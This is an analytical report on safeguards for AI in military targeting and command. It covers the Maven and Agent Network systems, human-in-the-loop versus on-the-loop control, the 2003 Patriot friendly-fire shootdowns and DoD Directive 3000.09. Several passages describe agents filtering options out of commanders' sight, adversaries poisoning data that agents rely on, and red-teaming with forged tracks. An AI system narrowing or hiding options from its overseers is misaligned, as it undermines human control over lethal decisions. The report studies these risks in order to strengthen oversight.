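# Safeguards for AI in military command and control: human approval, fail-safes, auditing and red-teaming

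## AI in military command and the four kinds of safeguard

Command and control (C2) is the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over assigned forces, together with the people, equipment and procedures that serve that commander. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work to merge the output of satellites, drones and radars into one picture, propose targets, compare ways of striking them and draft plans. Four kinds of safeguard are meant to keep such software under control: a person who must approve its proposals or can veto them, mechanisms that bring it to a safe state when something goes wrong, testing and red-teaming before it enters service, and records that outsiders can audit. Nobody can stage a real crisis in advance, so the people who field this software have to judge how it will behave in one from tests, exercises and earlier wars.

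### Command and control

The wording above follows the American definition. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, quote NATO's version. It also includes the implementation of orders, so it extends from the commander's intention to the unit that acts on it.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition in which command means setting intent and initial conditions, and control means changing those conditions as the situation develops. An admiral exercises command by ordering a task group to keep a strait open and stating which risks are acceptable, while staff officers exercise control when they move a frigate because a submarine has turned up. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an essay from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, compares command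 and control to an orchestra, in which the conductor sets tempo and style and the musicians play the notes, sometimes with freedom to improvise.

So far, AI is used mostly on the control side of command and control (C2), where authority can shift without anyone ordering it. Richard and colleagues borrow a scheme that describes any C2 arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Software that chooses which sensors to query next partly determines what the commander will know, even though the organisation chart stays the same.

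### One targeting cycle, and where AI enters it

Targeting is the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases that can overlap. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform, supports several of these phases, as an imagined strike illustrates. A satellite photographs what may be a mobile missile launcher on a road.

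In phase one, before the picture exists, the commander issues guidance on which targets matter most, what criteria an identification must meet, and who may approve a strike. If the staff use AI in this phase, they use it to help draft plans.

The image arrives with many others. US Central Command's installation of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The software combines these feeds on one map, and a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around the launcher. An analyst then reviews the label. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, the programme behind the system, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

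In target development (phase two), the staff work out whether a detected object does something for the adversary that bears on the commander's objectives, and how it ranks against other candidates. Military lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Software can nominate targets at this point, meaning that it proposes an object or a person for attack. Trabucco and Larsen discuss Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, used in the Gaza war, as examples. Nomination requires more judgement than detection. An analyst can check against the image whether an object is a launcher, but whether it is worth striking now also depends on the plan, the law and who lives nearby.

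Capabilities analysis (phase three) matches means to the target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user picks the detected object and compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm proposes and ranks them. The request then goes up the chain of command for the commander's decision and the assignment of forces (phase four). The unit that receives the order plans its mission in detail and strikes (phase five). In combat assessment (phase six), sensors are pointed at the road again, analysts judge whether the launcher is out of action, and their finding is entered into the system to inform the next round of targeting.

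The speed of this process depends on the kind of target. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about and can schedule. Dynamic targeting covers those that turn up too late for the plan, normally within the current 24-hour period, such as the moving launcher. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls some of these time-sensitive, meaning that they are fleeting and either very valuable or very dangerous to friendly forces. Software that saves minutes is most useful in these time-sensitive cases, but they also leave a reviewer the least time.

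### What is publicly known of Maven and Agent Network

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to the armed forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The project grew into the Smart System, a platform that Aalok Mehta of CSIS calls "essentially an overlay" on sensor data, intelligence about the enemy and troop positions (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief estimates that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

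Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. CSIS cites a figure of more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior official told a conference there were about 50,000 users by January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. In March the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent line in the defence budget.

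The published measures of performance all concern volume and efficiency. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to CSIS, and 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the official Harper quotes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that in exercises before the war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. Split evenly among 20 people, that pace would give each person 72 seconds per decision.

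These figures measure speed, volume and staff, but not how many objects were wrongly struck or wrongly spared. CSIS judges that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. That may be true, but output figures cannot establish it.

Much less is public about Agent Network. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, listed it among seven "pace-setting projects" in a new AI strategy, to be used "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to destroying it). The department launched it in June. Software agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The named contractors are Palantir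 and a smaller company, Lumbra, and the partners are the regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Perez, a reporter for the technology outlet MeriTalk, reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises rigorous testing and oversight. The announcement includes no test criteria, no list of the tools the agents may operate, and no rule for where preparing a choice ends and selecting a target begins. The missing rule matters because an agent that reviews fifty detections and shows the commander three has made a selection, in the ordinary sense of the word. Speaking about the wider spread of agents through the Pentagon, an intelligence security official from outside the programme said that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge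 and that governing them all will be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026).

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and agents

Both Maven and, by the department's description, Agent Network are decision-support systems: software that gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the act to a person. Such systems date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote their rules by hand as decision trees. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, place them on the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American colonel John Boyd described. Decision support helps with the first three steps. An autonomous weapon also performs the fourth: once someone has activated it, it selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. (The Pentagon's Directive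 3000.09 governs weapons of that sort.)

Decision-support systems and weapons can use the same underlying technique but differ in what the software is allowed to do. A vision model that draws boxes on an analyst's screen is part of a decision-support system, while a similar model that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target after the radio link to the operator has failed is part of a weapon. Wood and colleagues argue from cases like this that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another, and that people debating the subject should specify which system they mean.

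Still, the distinction between advice and action only settles who performs the final act. Project Ploughshares objects that decision-support tools can narrow the options a commander perceives, so that the human stays nominally in charge within "increasingly machine-shaped parameters". Staff officers have always filtered what reaches a commander, but a commander can ask an officer what was left out and why. It is much less clear that a commander could get a useful answer from a ranking algorithm. The objection doesn't erase the distinction, but it does mean that advisory systems need safeguards of their own.

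AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without instructions for each one, add a further complication. Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels. The model interprets, reasons and picks the next action. The agent is the model plus its scaffolding: a control loop that calls the model repeatedly, tools for querying a database or tasking a sensor, and a memory that carries results forward. The deployed system includes the agents, their operators and the organisation around them.

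One of their invented scenarios shows how the levels work in campaign planning. An orchestrating agent receives an objective from the commander and assigns separate subagents to model supplies, strike options and intelligence collection, then merges their answers into courses of action. It also keeps its planning history, so an option it drafted early influences what it proposes later. When the enemy moves, it revises its priorities without a human prompt.

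The levels can change independently, as Maven's history illustrates. Its language tools have run on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract language allowing "any lawful use" of the model, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Palantir says its software works with many models. If so, the model can be replaced while the platform keeps its name, screens and users, and evidence about the old combination may not hold for the new one.

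### Why a crisis is the hard setting

Targeting is disciplined guesswork, and a crisis makes each part of it less reliable. Air Force doctrine calls targeting "inherently estimative and anticipatory" and warns planners not to assume that the same action always has the same effect.

Time is short, and Project Ploughshares argues that faster targeting cycles raise the risk of unintended escalation because they leave less time for human checking just when the situation is most ambiguous. Information is also short, even though the volume of data may be enormous. Trabucco and Larsen warn that an adversary may poison the data a system depends on, and that the quantity of material may overwhelm the people overseeing it.

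False data is a particular concern in a system that merges its sources. Before Maven, analysts consulted separate machines, sometimes from printouts. This was slow and wasteful, but it kept the sources visibly separate, so a forged ship track on one terminal could look odd beside the others. On a single merged map, the forgery may already be blended with genuine reports unless the designers have preserved a record of where each item came from. An agent that picks its own sources adds another vulnerability, because an enemy who learns which sources it tends to pick can plant false data there.

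The lack of precedent is harder to fix. Models that learn from examples do best in situations resembling those examples, and a crisis often has no recorded precedent. Probasco describes a mild case from the development of Maven, in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and consulted the developers, who quickly improved it. This worked because the soldiers could see the decline and the engineers were at hand, in a programme that ran on a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback. An opening day of war with a thousand strikes leaves no time for such fixes, and deliberate deception is harder to notice than a change in the weather.

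### The four safeguards on the cycle

Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that the danger is a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". These roughly correspond to three of the safeguards, namely fail-safes, auditing and human approval, and the fourth is testing.

Human approval means that a person must authorise an action, or can at least stop it. Some systems wait for that person, others proceed unless stopped, and others run without anyone being able to intervene. Approval happens mainly in phase four, when the commander decides, with smaller approvals earlier, when an analyst confirms a label or the staff validate a target. By phase four, the commander is approving the product of several machine-assisted steps and sees the launcher largely as the software has presented it.

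A fail-safe puts a system into a predefined, less dangerous state when something goes wrong. In phases two to four that might mean withdrawing a recommendation when its sources conflict, or falling back on manual plotting. In phase five it might mean calling off a strike already under way, but after impact there is no safe state to return to.

Test and evaluation means gathering evidence in a planned way about how a system behaves and judging that evidence against stated criteria. In red-teaming, a separate group also tries to make the system fail as an adversary would, for instance by feeding it the forged ship track. Both should take place before phase one and again whenever the model, the data or the staff change. This requirement is hard to meet for agents whose memory changes with every use.

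In an audit, someone independent of the people who run the system examines its records and how it is used. The evidence comes from every phase, including which feeds supplied the detection, which version of the model ranked the options, what the commander saw, and how long the approval took. The audit takes place after combat assessment, too late to change the strike under review, and its findings can affect later strikes only if they reach the people who test the software and write the rules for approving its proposals.

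## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Forms of human control differ in what the system does if the person in charge does nothing, and in whether that person could stop it. For example, an operator at an air defence console may be looking at another screen when a new track (a moving object that the radar follows) appears. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, so it does not fire. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it, so it fires. With the human out of the loop, it also fires, and would have done so even if the operator had been watching, because nobody can intervene in time.

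What a system does when the operator is silent therefore shows whether it requires human approval, but not whether it is supervised or fully autonomous. Supervision also requires that the operator be able to object in time, which depends on the time available as well as the system's design. For example, a veto button does not provide meaningful supervision if the operator has only half a second to press it.

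Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can operate in two modes, which Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot holds fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it.

### How the Pentagon's categories fit

American policy uses different terms. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. If it also lets operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, it is called operator-supervised.

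| Model | If the operator does nothing | Can an objection stop the shot? | Nearest category in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The system holds fire | Nothing fires without consent | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | The system fires | Yes, if it comes in time | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The system fires | No | Autonomous, without operator supervision |

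Semi-autonomous weapons fit the "human in the loop" category only roughly, because selecting a target and consenting to a shot are different acts. A semi-autonomous weapon may track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected and time the shot. It may also be a homing missile that finds its target only after launch, provided the crew's procedures make it likely that nothing else will be in the seeker's view. Once launched, that missile does not wait for the operator's approval to strike. It counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, even though nobody may be able to intervene during the last part of its flight.

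Human approval is less specific still when it covers a group of targets. An operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank in general. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes guided munitions that release smaller munitions over such a group, each of which picks its own target within it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. If they may, they are acting on a person's approval of a group that no longer exists.

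A machine can also change category without any change to its hardware. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each engagement, which is a human in the loop. Automatic settings are not new. According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Phalanx and Aegis on Navy ships, Patriot on land and the Harpy loitering munition can all engage targets under set conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. None of this breaks American policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a human in the loop.

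### Why a larger raid forces a change of default

An invented example shows how time pressure pushes a defender from requiring an operator's approval to giving the operator only a veto. Suppose a ship must fire within 30 seconds of detecting an incoming missile. Its software takes 10 seconds to classify a track, and its one operator takes 15 seconds to review and approve each engagement. A single missile takes 10 + 15 = 25 seconds, which is within the limit. If two missiles arrive together, the software can classify both at once, but the operator must review them one after the other. The second approval comes at 10 + 15 + 15 = 40 seconds, ten seconds too late. In general, *n* tracks take 10 + 15*n* seconds, so the operator can approve only one engagement in time.

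The crew could try to gain review time in other ways. A second operator could cover a second track, as long as the two could divide the work without conferring. A radar with a longer reach would help, but reviewing ten missiles would require 160 seconds of warning. The operator could also spend less time on each track, but four tracks would leave five seconds each, which is enough to press a button and probably too little to question a label. The operator could approve the whole raid as one group, but would then also approve firing on any friendly aircraft mixed into it. The remaining option is to reverse the default, so that the system fires at everything it has classified as hostile unless the operator objects.

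But the veto gives the operator no extra time to think. If the system holds each shot until the last moment, the operator has 20 seconds between classification and launch, enough to examine one track. In a raid of eight, the system fires on the other seven without human review, so the operator is effectively out of the loop for those. If the system fires as soon as it has classified a track, the operator can only try to abort the interceptor in flight. Real crews can need far longer than 20 seconds to stop a mistake. When USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in 2024, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

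The default therefore decides what happens to the tracks that nobody has time to examine. If the system needs approval to fire, any real missiles among them get through, whereas if it fires unless an operator vetoes, it shoots down any friendly aircraft among them. Let *p* be the chance that a track labelled hostile really is hostile, *H* the harm of letting a missile through and *F* the harm of destroying a friendly aircraft. Firing at an unexamined track does less expected harm than holding fire only if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. In a mass missile attack with no friendly aircraft nearby, *p* is close to one and the veto makes sense. When there are only a few enemy missiles among many friendly aircraft, *p* can be much lower even though the software is no worse at classifying.

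The directive partly allows for this by exempting some operator-supervised weapons from the senior review that most other autonomous weapons must pass. The exemption covers weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against saturation attacks and engage only objects, not people.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode was designed for mass attacks. Its engineers adapted the logic from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be mistaken for missiles, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, official guidance was that units should not use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles flew too fast for step-by-step human control, so crews switched to automatic. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war trusting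 the automatic mode far too much.

The airspace over Iraq in 2003 was very different from what Safeguard's designers had in mind. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one and judged Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol poorly suited to those conditions. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US units made eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two that destroyed allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Those two errors amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but 18 percent of the US engagements.

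The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. An electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) does not name the firing mode, but it describes the crew as launching the missile. If that is literally right, a human was in the loop, and the Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had done nothing. The British board of inquiry thought the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the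 crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The British board traced the error largely to decisions others had made earlier. The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a landing aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that every coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit and saw little of the wider air picture. The board calls this isolation "autonomous" operation, which is unrelated to the automatic firing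 mode. The Army had also taught Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the engagement mode on automatic. In automatic mode, the system would fire unless an operator vetoed the shot, but only if a launcher was ready. With every launcher on standby, it behaved like a system that waits for approval.

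On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a missile, found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it. On this account, nobody had decided to fire, but the order to get ready had changed the human role from approving engagements to vetoing them.

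Central Command gave a different version. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), investigators found that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, that each report made the others more confident, and that the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Both versions may describe the same order, which was a command to fire in Central Command's version and a misunderstanding in the other. If Central Command is right, several people agreed to the shot, and their agreement made a mistake look well supported. The interceptor could still have been aborted in flight. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand, but Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Central Command decided against any discipline.

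The Army board also held that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. Tests before the war had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that the operators' training never covered this. Hawley's team described the crews' reliance on the software as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

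Most of the remedies moved back towards requiring human approval before firing. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. This protected pilots, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and it was luck that no more missiles came. An Army briefing recommended manual operation and warned against isolated batteries, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Engineers later added a control named Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal (2011). Instructors also began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question the system's labels. However, training did not become much longer,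 and in 2017 Hawley wrote that tests of new Patriot software still produced similar errors, especially in unexpected situations.

Weapon Safe suits a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. In a mass attack it would face the same problem as in the two-missile raid, and Hawley accepts that near-autonomous operation is sometimes necessary then. So commanders have to choose the default based on the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft they expect, and whoever gives an order has to know which default is in force.

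### What the software settles before anyone approves

The crew in the Tornado case saw the symbol for a missile, not an ambiguous object that they had to identify themselves. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026), two researchers at the US National Defense University, share Project Ploughshares' worry about software that narrows a commander's options. They object that the software has settled part of the decision before anyone approves it. They have newer systems in mind, but the objection fits this case well.

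The objection is stronger if one asks, for each step and not only the last, what happens when the human stays silent. In the earlier example, an agent reviews fifty detections and shows the commander three. The commander is in the loop for those three, but does not know the other 47 exist and so cannot stop the agent from discarding them. One of the 47 may be the radar return that would have exposed a target as a decoy. The human is out of the loop for the filtering, even though the owners can truthfully describe the system as a whole as subject to human approval.

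Human approval can still be useful when software filters what the approver sees, since human staff filter information too. The British board believed that the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a better view of the wider air picture. That view would have come from headquarters, independently of the battery's own classification. Approval seems to be worth about as much as the approver can learn from other sources, which may be very little if a merged display shows only the software's version of events.

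In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue for changing the definition so that software which fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike counts as a weapon system itself, alongside the drones and missiles it directs. Their proposed wording covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would include command software that runs an air battle by itself, but not a ranking tool that stops for an officer's approval, the case that worries Annett and Giordano. Bondar and Mande also write that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall within the directive's scope. This broader reading includes the ranking tool, along with much ordinary staff software.

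### Proposals to move human control upstream

If the final approval comes too late, people could make their choices earlier. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano propose writing the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights that apply throughout an operation. They accept that requiring human approval for every intermediate step would lose the speed that makes the software attractive.

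Their mathematical sketch borrows from signal processing, where a filter strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. A(*f*) is the agent's behaviour, separated into parts by how quickly they change. The slow parts include the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast parts are reactions to local events. A weighting function W(*f*) sets how strongly each part affects the system's actual behaviour, S(*f*). In an ordinary filter, this would mean S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*). An admiral who wants to keep a strait open without firing first might use this scheme to keep the rule against firing first at full weight and give less weight to the ships' sudden reactions to approaching boats.

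An engineer could not build much from this, because Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision, who sets the weights or how anyone would test them. They also define S(*f*) inconsistently, as the system's behaviour in their text and as "supervisory constraints" in the caption to their diagram. Speed is also a doubtful guide to importance. Firing a missile is quick but has permanent consequences, and a filter that damped all quick reactions would also damp missile defence.

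Patriot's history partly supports the idea but also gives reason for caution. People had decided in advance what the system would count as an anti-radiation missile, and that decision contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The British board's solution was also to choose in advance, by setting tighter criteria based on the known threat from Iraq, which might well have saved the aircraft. But choices made in advance cover only the situations that somebody foresaw, and a bad one affects every battery that runs the same software.

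In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano describe a version of Synthesized Command and Control that includes mandatory human approval at "defined escalation thresholds". (This is hard to reconcile with their Breaking Defense essay, which argues against making the software halt at crucial points for human input.) Some thresholds would be easy to write, such as "no weapon release inside another state's waters without approval", which depends on a charted boundary. Annett and Giordano define none, however, and in a crisis the important thresholds concern how an adversary will interpret an action, which no sensor can measure. If the software itself estimates whether an action is escalatory, an action it wrongly classes as safe will go ahead without approval. A series of small steps could also escalate a crisis without any one of them reaching the threshold. Every checkpoint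 also needs a default for when nobody responds to the request for approval.

The model's autonomy is also adjustable. Annett and Giordano set out five levels, ranging from software that only assists a human decision-maker to software that directs itself, where human control consists of validation before deployment and limits in doctrine. They call for deeper human involvement in high-risk situations and allow more autonomy, with safeguards, in time-sensitive ones. A crisis is often both high-risk and time-sensitive, which puts the two rules in conflict. For example, a warship that detects a possible missile in a tense strait has seconds to respond and could start a war by responding wrongly. Annett and Giordano do not say which rule takes precedence.

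Somebody also has to change the level, and the people affected have to know that it has changed. The tactical director on 2 April 2003 made such a change, apparently without realising it. To prevent a repetition, an adjustable system would need a rule about who may change the level and a display of the current level at every console. It would probably also need a pause between any change and the first shot, which in a raid would use up part of the same 30 seconds.

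## What military rules require of human judgment

For American forces, Directive 3000.09 partly determines whether a crew may leave a weapon in automatic mode. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Its central standard is that people must keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when using autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision, and congressional committees approved defence bills that would either turn parts of the directive into law or tell the Pentagon to update it.

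### What the American standard asks for

The standard requires weapon designers to leave room for human judgment over the use of force, which covers more than a single shot. A commander who decides where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what has exercised that judgment, even if nobody approves the individual engagements. The standard leaves open how much judgment is "appropriate". The glossary in the Department of Defense's directive defines "failure", "fielding" and "target selection", but not "appropriate" levels of judgment.

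Other requirements make the rule on human judgment more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The controls must show a trained operator the system's status and make clear which actions are the operator's and which the system will take by itself. A clear status display might have helped the Patriot tactical director on 2 April 2003. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment, which would have been hard for the Army to do for its Patriot crews of 2003.

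The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and states that this does not mean avoiding risk by never engaging targets. The rules therefore allow for some unintended engagements, and officials have to decide what level is acceptable for each weapon.

On this reading, the ship in the earlier example, with one operator and eight incoming missiles, could fire unless vetoed and still comply with the directive. Its officers would have exercised their judgment beforehand, when they concluded that few friendly aircraft were nearby and changed the default. The directive does not tie the appropriate level of judgment to the time available, though one would expect the level to be higher for a planned strike on a building, which leaves hours for review.

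### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Weapons that select their own targets generally need two rounds of approval, each from three senior officials. The first comes before formal development begins, from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, that there is a plan for realistic testing, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

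Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place, and the three officials need evidence instead of plans. The controls, doctrine and training must "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way crews use the weapon.

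A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. The meaning of "substantially" is especially important when engineers retrain a weapon's AI model often, because small updates can add up to a different weapon over a year. A Pentagon working group advises on whether a given system needs review.

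Four groups of weapons skip the senior reviews but remain subject to the rest of the directive. Other systems fall outside it altogether.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a target the operator selected | Yes | No |
| Operator-supervised defence of a crewed ship or base against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Operator-supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects | Yes | No |
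| Autonomous jammer, or another non-lethal and non-kinetic weapon, used against equipment | Yes | No |
| Drone that picks its own targets within an area | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous cyber capability | No | No |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | No | No |
| Staff software that ranks targets and is not part of a weapon system | No | No |

Whether a weapon needs the reviews depends on every mode in which it is meant to work, not only the usual one. A drone whose crew normally approves each strike still needs them if it also has a mode for striking without crew approval. Regional commanders must get the senior approval before using an exempt weapon in a way that would take it outside the exemption. These two provisions deal fairly well with systems that can change category without a hardware change.

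In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The waiver paragraph does not define urgency, set a time limit or require anyone to inform Congress. The waiver covers only the senior reviews, so fewer people would check the weapon, but it would still have to meet the design standard and pass the legal review that each armed service must carry out, which appear elsewhere in the directive.

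People outside the Pentagon can rarely tell which of these routes a weapon has taken. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters at its release that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense).

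### Software that only recommends

Most of the AI now in command and control falls into the last row of the table. The directive excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so a decision-support platform such as Maven is usually understood to need neither of the senior reviews.

The boundary is odd because the directive regulates the same functions, such as identifying targets and cueing them to an operator, when they are built into a weapon. Designers of a missile battery that performs these functions must meet the human judgment standard and the rules on displays, testing and training. These requirements don't obviously apply when a program on a headquarters screen performs the same functions and an officer passes the result to the battery.

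The directive could arguably be read more broadly, to cover targeting software. It takes its meaning of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which includes the related equipment, services and personnel that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. If a drone unit cannot find anything to strike without its targeting software, the software looks like related equipment. The argument is weaker for a battery that could fire without the software. Bondar and Mande's proposal to count such software as a weapon would remove the doubt by changing the definition.

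Some rules already apply to recommendation software. The law of war covers every strike, including those that software recommends. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020 and reprinted in the directive, are worded to cover all its AI. Under them, personnel should "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", and relevant staff should be able to audit methods and data sources. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department already uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. But general principles and an assessment framework are weaker than a review in which three named officials can refuse to let a system enter service.

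The difference matters because some errors start well before any weapon is involved. Early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Reviewing the weapon would probably not have uncovered an old entry in a target database.

In the same article, a defence official described the position much more simply, telling NOTUS that established policy includes "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official cited Directive 3000.09 for the claim that an operator "has always been in the loop" whenever forces used autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require an operator in the loop, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that work without one. The historical claim is also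 wrong if "in the loop" means that a person approves each engagement, because Patriot has had an automatic mode since the 1980s.

On a more generous reading, the official may have meant that a person decides to begin an operation and is accountable for it, since the statement goes on to place responsibility with the operator and the chain of command. In that sense, a human could be in the loop for a drone that spends an hour choosing its own targets. The assurance would then be true, but a listener would learn almost nothing from it about who, if anyone, examines a target before the drone attacks it.

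### The revision ordered in June 2026

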